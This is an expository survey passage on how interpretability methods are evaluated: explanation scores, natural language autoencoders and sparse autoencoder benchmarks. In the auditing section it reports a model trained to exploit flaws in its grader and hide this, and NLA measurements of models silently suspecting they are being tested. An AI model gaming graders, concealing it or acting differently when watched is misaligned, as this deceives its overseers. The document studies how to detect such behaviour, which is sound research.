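Here a is the true activation at a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions have a perfect positive linear relationship with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recalculated the scores of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release and found an average of only 0.16.

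Paulo and colleagues introduced two simpler tests that need much less compute. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts whether each one activates the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. If the description is "American football positions", the scorer should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.

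To see how detection exposes a bad description, suppose that a feature is active whenever a person's name occurs for the second time in a passage. We test it on ten active and ten inactive passages. Two of the active passages repeat the name "John", and the others repeat other names. Eight of the inactive passages repeat some ordinary word, such as "the". If the scorer applies each description perfectly, the results are:

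| Description | Active passages accepted | Inactive passages accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's name that has already occurred | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Any word that has already occurred | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 60% |
| The name "John", if it has already occurred | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 60% |

The last two descriptions have the same accuracy, but "any word" is too broad and includes inactive passages, while "John" is too narrow and misses active ones. Reporting the two middle columns separately shows which problem a description has.

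The choice of passages can hide either problem. If the feature is strongest on "John" and we test only its ten strongest passages, the narrow description gets a perfect score. If none of the inactive passages contains a person's name, the description "any person's name" also gets a perfect score, even though it leaves out the repetition. To catch this error, we need inactive passages in which a name occurs only once.

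Random sampling rarely supplies such near misses. Paulo and colleagues suggest using passages that activate features with similar directions in the dictionary but do not activate the feature being tested. They cite earlier work in which many descriptions could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

Testing a description on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes it look more precise than it is. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a description matches every active passage and 5% of inactive ones. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 97.5%. But if only one passage in 1,000 is active, the description will match about 51 passages per 1,000, and only one of them will activate the feature.

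### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 descriptions in several ways and measured how similarly each pair of scores ranked them. The rank correlation was 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Two other scores, one based on how similar a description and a passage are as vectors and one based on whether the description makes the passage easier to predict, correlated well with each other (0.79) but poorly with simulation (0.28 and 0.15).

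Some of this disagreement is informative because the scores test different things. One description, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. It was enough to tell marked links from other marked text, but it didn't specify which part of the link activates the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it identified the right type of word but not the passages in which the feature responds to it.

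Human ratings of 81 descriptions agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the raters judged how well a description matched passages of text, which is roughly what the automated scores also measure, so the agreement between them doesn't show that the descriptions explain what the features do in the model.

### Testing a description on the model's output

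A description can predict perfectly when a feature is active and still give no information about the feature's effect, as with a "repeated name" feature that nothing later in the model uses. Paulo and colleagues cite a stricter test by Huang and colleagues (2023), which found that the usual scores for a neuron's description are a poor guide to how well it predicts the result of intervening on the neuron.

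A feature's effect can also be easy to describe when the text that activates it is not. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to write words associated with reputation. The feature is active where such words are likely to come next, and predicting this from the text would require reproducing much of the model's own computation. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

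Their solution is intervention scoring. They let the model write with and without a boost to the feature, and then measure how much more probable the boosted text makes the description, according to a separate language model:

score = average of [log p(description | boosted text) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

A strong enough boost would make almost any feature easy to describe, because the model would write the same thing every time. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the boost. Real features scored higher than random ones, and the descriptions scored higher than randomly assigned descriptions. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature that looks uninterpretable from its inputs may have a clear effect on the output.

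Boosting a feature shows what it can do, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary text. As with the dormant directions in GPT-2, the boost may produce an effect that never occurs in a normal run. A better test would also ablate the feature in passages where it is naturally active and check whether the described effect gets weaker.

### High scores without reading the description

In fuzzing, the scorer is supposed to use the description to judge the marked tokens. Chen found that ignoring the description and answering "yes" if the middle token is marked often works better. He examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features, which covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The active passages were each 17 tokens long, and the feature was strongest on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The middle-token rule had an accuracy of 97.9% (averaged over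 active and inactive passages), compared with 83.8% for the language models that had served as scorers.

The runs didn't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software, inferring which version Neuronpedia had used. When he assumed instead that the marks in inactive passages were at random positions, the rule's accuracy fell to 88.0%. But a rule based only on the number of marks, not their positions, was 96.9% accurate. The software had put an average of 3.6 marks in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones.

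Other test sets had different cues. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software always marks the same position in an inactive passage, so a rule that uses this position can score 97.8%. The explainer has also already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature. OpenAI's data lists each neuron's five strongest passages first, and predicting activity throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have exploited it.

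It is less clear whether the other scorers used the cues. For 50 features, Chen checked the few passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages in which the middle token was unmarked, and rejected all five inactive passages in which it was marked. This suggests that they weren't following the middle-token rule, but there are too few passages to be sure. But their accuracy rose with the accuracy of the rule that counts marks, so they may have used the number of marks.

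Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 features with and without the position cue. With a commercial model called Jev as the scorer, scores averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on passages cut at random positions. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in the share that were active, so the cue may not explain the whole drop. The features ranked similarly on both sets (correlation 0.732), so Chen's results don't show that the cue misled researchers about which features have the best descriptions.

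They do show that a score means little without a baseline. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get on the same test without the description. Shuffling the descriptions among features is another useful control. On the randomly cut passages, shuffling reduced Jev's average from 0.331 to 0.013, so Jev must have been using the descriptions.

### The same feature can get a different score

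A score should also stay roughly the same when researchers make arbitrary changes to the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability as:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

The variance within a feature is how much its score changes between versions of the test. The table gives Pythia's value first, then Apertus's. A value near 1 means the test consistently separates features with good scores from those with bad ones. Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor, and an estimate can fall slightly below zero.

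| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly changed when the researchers paraphrased a description, as we would hope. But both became unreliable when the researchers used a new random sample of passages from the same source. Fuzzing, the score that agreed best with human ratings, was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

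Testing on a different source of text can change a score for good reasons, since a feature for computer code will look different on Wikipedia. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than chance would predict. The difference in text is a less convincing explanation here, because both are general collections of web text.

On Pythia, individual features moved up and down the ranking across four sources of text, but the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. Averages hide these changes, which also explains why Paulo and colleagues could find that the choice of dataset makes little difference. They compared typical scores, not the ranking of individual features.

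Reliability may be low because the scores are pure noise, or because the descriptions are similar in quality, which would leave little real difference to detect. In either case, one run of the test is a poor way to choose the best-described features for further study.

A researcher who tests each type of SAE only once can't tell a small advantage from a lucky sample. For simulation on Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues found that the random sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. However, they compared only three types, which may be about equally interpretable.

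### Natural language autoencoders

Activations can also be described without a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models at Anthropic to translate an activation into English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short pieces of text about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone.

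Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require readable text. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a passage. After this training, the variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that led to better reconstructions and penalize it for departing too far from its initial way of writing. The finished NLAs,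 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached 0.6 to 0.8. These numbers measure how closely the reconstructed vectors match the originals, not how many of the statements in the text are true.

Many of the statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model break each description into claims and check them against the passage the activation came from. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

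The developers therefore advise users to read the text for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method. They warn that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a particular statement. An NLA also reads only one layer, and activations may contain information that it can't put into words.

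### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the false claims result from how NLAs are scored. Suppose a description includes the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. In that case, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction away from the target.

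The example is deliberately extreme. Šekrst and Geld accept that a claim about what the model is doing can affect the reconstruction, but they argue that the verbalizer is scored on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had run a similar test, deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, which suggests that truth helps. But among the false claims, deleting those related to the passage worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld say we should expect this pattern if the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, because true claims are usually the closest. The trends were also noisy, and all the claims were about the passage rather than the model's own processing,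 where the argument matters most.

The best evidence that NLA text describes the activation, rather than just serving as a code for reconstructing it, comes from editing the text. Before Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming line ending in "rabbit", the NLA text for the end of the previous line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the text to their mouse equivalents, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead.

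In another experiment, a system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. Editing the NLA text to say that even numbers were penalised made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The result shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it represents a belief. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

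*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) more directly tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it, using one publicly released NLA. The test used the NLA's reconstructor to turn texts into vectors and checked which vector was closest to the original activation. The NLA's text beat texts about activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a copy of itself with a single claim made false only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is compatible with guessing.

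The test made only 35 comparisons and treated the NLA's own text as true, although such texts often contain errors. If the original claim was already false, there was no reason to expect it to give a better reconstruction than the alternative. Still, the result shows how an NLA can identify activations perfectly while giving a reader little basis for choosing between two similar accounts. Rewriting the texts without changing their meaning had little effect on the reconstruction, so a private code between the two parts of the NLA is unlikely to explain the result.

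### Evidence from auditing tasks

The developers built NLAs mainly to find out why a model behaved as it did, especially when its output doesn't state the reason. One use is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and counted a response as "aware" if any of the resulting texts referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% in ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested.

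The measure also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic, or steered the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the NLA may instead be detecting that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark, in which case the measure would change in the same way. The developers say the measure is useful only for comparisons and doesn't show how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

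In one task with a known answer, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, but agents with an SAE could not do so reliably. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a strange behaviour to its cause, and made little difference to how many of these behaviours they found.

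Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed further tests on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. (Mossing also worked on the original NLAs.) They asked Qwen to judge the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blogger, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA texts about its own activations than when it read the document. The NLA evidently extracted information that was in Qwen's activations but that Qwen couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this.

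In a harder test, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question with a misleading hint, and a judge had to decide from the NLA text whether the hint had caused the error. The researchers knew the answer because they had also asked the question without the hint. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of their improvements to the NLA raised it much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who found that using NLAs as well as the transcript did not improve predictions of whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

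Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says that the texts become more informative as the reconstructions improve. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, performance on every test improved early in training. Later, the reconstructions kept improving, as did performance on some tests, but performance got worse on two others. One was on the historical period of books and the other on the techniques Qwen used for maths problems. The maths result is weaker evidence because the judge decided only whether the technique was plausible, not whether Qwen had used it. But the decline on historical periods, where the right answer is known, supports Šekrst and Geld's view that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better description.

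Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in, rather than to reconstruct it. Their training uses examples for which researchers know the answer. But the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers caution that their single, narrow set of training questions probably made these problems worse.

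### Checking claim by claim

A description can contain both true and false statements, so several researchers propose checking each statement separately. A person or a language model can check statements about the input passage by comparing them with it. This doesn't quite test whether the statements match the activation, because the model being interpreted may have misread the passage. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs "implausible" instead of false.

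Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the NLA's texts for nearby tokens. This is a convenient filter, but an NLA that describes one activation wrongly may make the same mistake for nearby ones. Another check is to delete the claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets, but they say this check is weak.

Denamganaï proposes testing each text against alternatives that are equally specific but differ in one claim, and rewarding NLAs during training for telling them apart. Bazzani and Mossing tried a different reward, in which a language model checked the claims against the passage and its likely continuations. When they used it only for a short final phase of training, the claims became considerably more accurate, but the NLA became worse at reporting concepts that the researchers had inserted into Qwen's activations. When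 they used a similar reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims by becoming vague. For example, a text that had wrongly named particular universities now mentioned only an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Scoring accuracy alone therefore favours overly broad descriptions, so the score has to reward specificity too.

Claims about the model's processing need a different kind of evidence. Šekrst and Geld require that something observable would go wrong if such a claim were false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to meeting this requirement when they gave Opus 4.6 a sum to solve with a tool they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was relying on it. In a separate analysis, which estimates how much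 each SAE feature contributes to an answer, the earlier calculation also had more influence than the tool's result. To test the claim by intervention, researchers could replace the stored answer with one from a different sum and check whether Opus then reports that number.

An equivalent test for the claim that the model believes it is being tested would separate that belief from the appearance of the prompt. Researchers could compare artificial-looking prompts from real users with realistic prompts that reveal in passing that they are part of a test. If the NLA mentions an evaluation only for the artificial-looking prompts, it is probably responding to their style.

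## Testing a dictionary of features

Description scores assess one SAE feature at a time. The dictionary as a whole also needs testing, because many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations with few active entries. The ideal test would compare the dictionary with the model's true features. Nobody has a list of those, so researchers rely on indirect measures, and a bad dictionary can score well on any of them.

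### What the usual measures reward

Researchers usually report reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, and sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on a token. Readers need to consider the two together. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature, but it would be a lookup table with an entry for each activation and would not explain any of them.

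Sparsity can also distort features through what researchers call feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "pig" and "mammal" separately. A dictionary that matches the model needs two active features when the text mentions a pig. If the dictionary's "pig" direction already includes the mammal part, one active feature reconstructs the activation just as well, so training favours that dictionary. The "mammal" feature is then inactive on pigs, which makes the label "mammal" wrong, and the feature's other examples don't show the error.

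Another measure replaces the activations with their reconstructions and lets the model continue:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − model's own loss)

Replacing a layer's activations with zeros raises the loss so much that an SAE can score well on this scale even when its reconstructions make the model much worse. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.0, but rises to 13.0 with zeros and to 3.5 with the SAE's reconstructions. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, even though the probability the model gives to the right token has fallen by about 40% on (geometric) average.

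Sparse probing tests whether a dictionary captures particular concepts. The researcher takes labelled texts, such as positive and negative reviews, finds the *k* features whose activity differs most between the two groups, and trains a simple classifier on them. High accuracy with *k* = 1 suggests that a single feature tracks the concept. But in a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, one may correlate with the concept by chance.

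Causal editing tests features by intervening on them. In a test called RAVEL, the researcher copies some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as its language. The score averages success at making the intended change and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The test also learns which features to copy, so it can build an effective edit from many features that mean little individually.

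In steering, the researcher sets one feature to a chosen strength α while the model writes, and checks whether the text changes as the label predicts. The common procedure adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If *z* is the feature's ordinary activation and *d* its direction, this amounts to:

h_new = h + (α − z) × d

The other features cancel out, so steering tests one direction and gives no information about the rest of the dictionary.

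### Whether benchmarks can rank dictionaries

SAEBench combines eight measures, and Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They found that better reconstruction did not reliably mean better results on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific features together in nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations slightly worse than their best rivals but did better on absorption, probing and editing. Increasing dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved description scores and loss recovered, but made absorption worse for nearly every design.

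Chanin checked the benchmark he helped build in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He scored one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the test's random seed, and calculated how far apart the scores from two single runs must be for the difference to be reliable.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Description accuracy | 0.839 | 0.016 |
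| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. Spurious correlation removal tests whether ablating features can stop a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue, such as gender. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. When the tests ablated 500 features, both scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result with 20 features. Ten times as much training data raised an SAE's description score from 0.692 to 0.736 but lowered its spurious correlation removal score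 from 0.229 to −0.084.

The remaining measures can separate very different SAEs but often cannot separate similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three seeds each. The variants differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. When probing used one feature and five datasets, a different variant scored best for each seed. If a researcher trains each variant only once, the best score may therefore be due to the seed.

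### Features that reconstruct well but are wrong

Researchers can measure recovery directly on synthetic activations because they choose the true features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built each 100-dimensional activation by adding about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four SAE designs, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

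When every feature was equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 (cosine similarity above 0.8). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions.

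They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct well while missing most of the rare features, which is worrying for anyone looking for rare behaviour.

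The features in this experiment occurred independently, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test with correlated and hierarchical features, and again found that reconstruction quality was not a reliable guide to feature quality. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it with 20 active features, TopK did best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between true features and their nearest matches. The others scored 0.31 to 0.44, even though they explained 77% to 84% of the variance.

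A dictionary entry has to match the true feature's direction, and the encoder also has to activate it at the right time. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) used ablation and steering to test features that had passed a similarity threshold of 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of them had no causal effect, because the matching entry was never active when the true feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the figure was as high as 77%. In the same test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts, it was 14%.

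### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing answer key with a comparison. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three kinds of SAE that they had prevented from learning fully:

- Frozen Decoder: the dictionary's directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each one.
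- Frozen Encoder: the encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

If the usual measures detect meaningful features, normally trained SAEs should easily beat all three baselines. In the main comparison, they scored 0.90 against the baselines' 0.87 on the accuracy of descriptions, 0.72 against 0.69 on probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 on editing.

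Those figures don't all come from one baseline, however. The full results for BatchTopK, averaged over three seeds with 160 active features, look less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
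| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The Frozen Decoder nearly matches the trained SAE at probing with one feature, but its editing score is close to 0.5, the score expected from an edit that does nothing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE at editing but does much worse at probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is too strong. The editing results for the other two layers are hard to use because even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

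The baselines are also less random than they sound. A description score depends on when a feature is active, and in both decoder baselines the encoder is free to learn this. Scores do fall when a feature's activity is largely left to chance, as with the Frozen Encoder, where only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has more freedom than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary true feature, and infer that it succeeds without learning meaningful directions. But a direction can stay within the limit and still turn a long way towards a feature:

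new direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × true feature

If the starting direction is at right angles to the feature, the new direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline could therefore contain strong traces of thousands of real features. Tightening the limit to 0.95 would still allow a similarity of about 0.3, which may be why the editing score fell only to 0.68.

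Even so, the measures remain inadequate. A probing score of 0.72 can't be good evidence for a dictionary's directions if fixed random directions score 0.69, and the gap is smaller than the 0.035 needed between single runs of that test, according to Chanin's analysis. Korznikov and colleagues criticize how the field evaluates SAEs rather than SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that narrower conclusion. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

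### SAEs trained on untrained models

The baselines above randomise the SAE, but Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models with random weights, and on a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

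The control scored near chance on fuzzing, one of the description scores, while the random models scored far closer to the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. Reconstruction scores were also often similar for random and trained models. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

A likely explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, and an untrained model still gives it a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a "serendipitous" feature even though the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. The usual averages don't show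 this difference.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Karvonen and other researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the software that writes and scores the descriptions. This fits Chen's finding that a scorer can often pass fuzzing without reading the description. But the software probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the control went through the same software and failed.

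### Different dictionaries for the same model

If an SAE found the features that a model uses, retraining it should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs were less stable than the older ReLU design, even at equal sparsity, although TopK had recovered synthetic features best. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

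The unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of unstable features nevertheless covered similar regions of activation space in every run. Two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions, so a claim about the plane may hold up even if claims about the individual directions do not.

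Reconstruction quality does not show whether a dictionary is stable across seeds. In experiments with limited compute, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that reconstruction could appear to have converged while dictionaries from different seeds were barely more alike than random ones. Some newer methods train for stability. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites Jedryszek and Crook (2026), who penalised the SAE's weights during training and found that more features recurred across seeds and steering became more reliable. Agreement between seeds is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be valid, because every run could learn the same wrong feature.

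### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers can also justify a dictionary by showing that it is useful, but then they have to compare it with simpler tools. Karvonen and colleagues found that every SAE clearly beat the raw coordinates of the residual stream at probing with one feature. Those coordinates scored 0.65 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which is easy to beat, since the Frozen Decoder scored 0.69. Karvonen and colleagues also report that simple baselines beat SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. Chanin cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the basis for the 113-dataset probing test, as one of the works that question the quality of SAEs relative to supervised methods. Supervised methods learn a direction from labelled examples, so they have an advantage whenever the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

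The best-known negative result is about steering. *AxBench* (2025) asks a model to follow ordinary instructions while a method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A language model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the harmonic mean combines the ratings:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This penalises weak steering that leaves out the concept as well as strong steering that wrecks the text. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model to mention the concept worked much better than either.

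Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAE steering did poorly on AxBench largely because of how features were chosen and labelled. AxBench had used feature labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features of Gemma 2 9B to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, on several forums, though it still did worse than prompting.

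The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because the LoRA figures come from AxBench's own concepts. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that simpler labels can't explain the whole improvement, because SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone.

More interestingly, the procedure worked almost as well when they chose features only by when the features were active, without checking their effect on the output. For these features, a label based on the input also predicted what the feature does. This is good evidence for the features they kept, but it doesn't extend to the whole dictionary, because randomly chosen features with their published labels steered about as poorly as AxBench had reported.

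### The case for SAEs

Selected features can evidently work even when the average feature doesn't. This makes SAEs suitable for exploration, where a researcher uses one to find directions that nobody thought to label, then tests the promising ones individually. Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs on similar grounds. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which limits its use in products, but they think it can reassure researchers that a label is more than a quirk of one dataset.

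Some comparisons with random baselines also favour SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing models, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the input, so a random network would have less structure to carry over from it. In an image model, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that trained dictionaries reconstructed activations better than dictionaries with random directions and used fewer active features. The random ones needed up to 1,177 active features per token, so comparing reconstruction alone would have understated the difference.

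Another response is to supervise the training. *TaxoSAE* (2026) trains its features with labels from a taxonomy, which gives each feature an intended meaning that researchers can check. However, this supervision can't cover concepts that nobody has listed yet, and the main attraction of an SAE is that it might find them.

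## Checking against null models and repeated analyses

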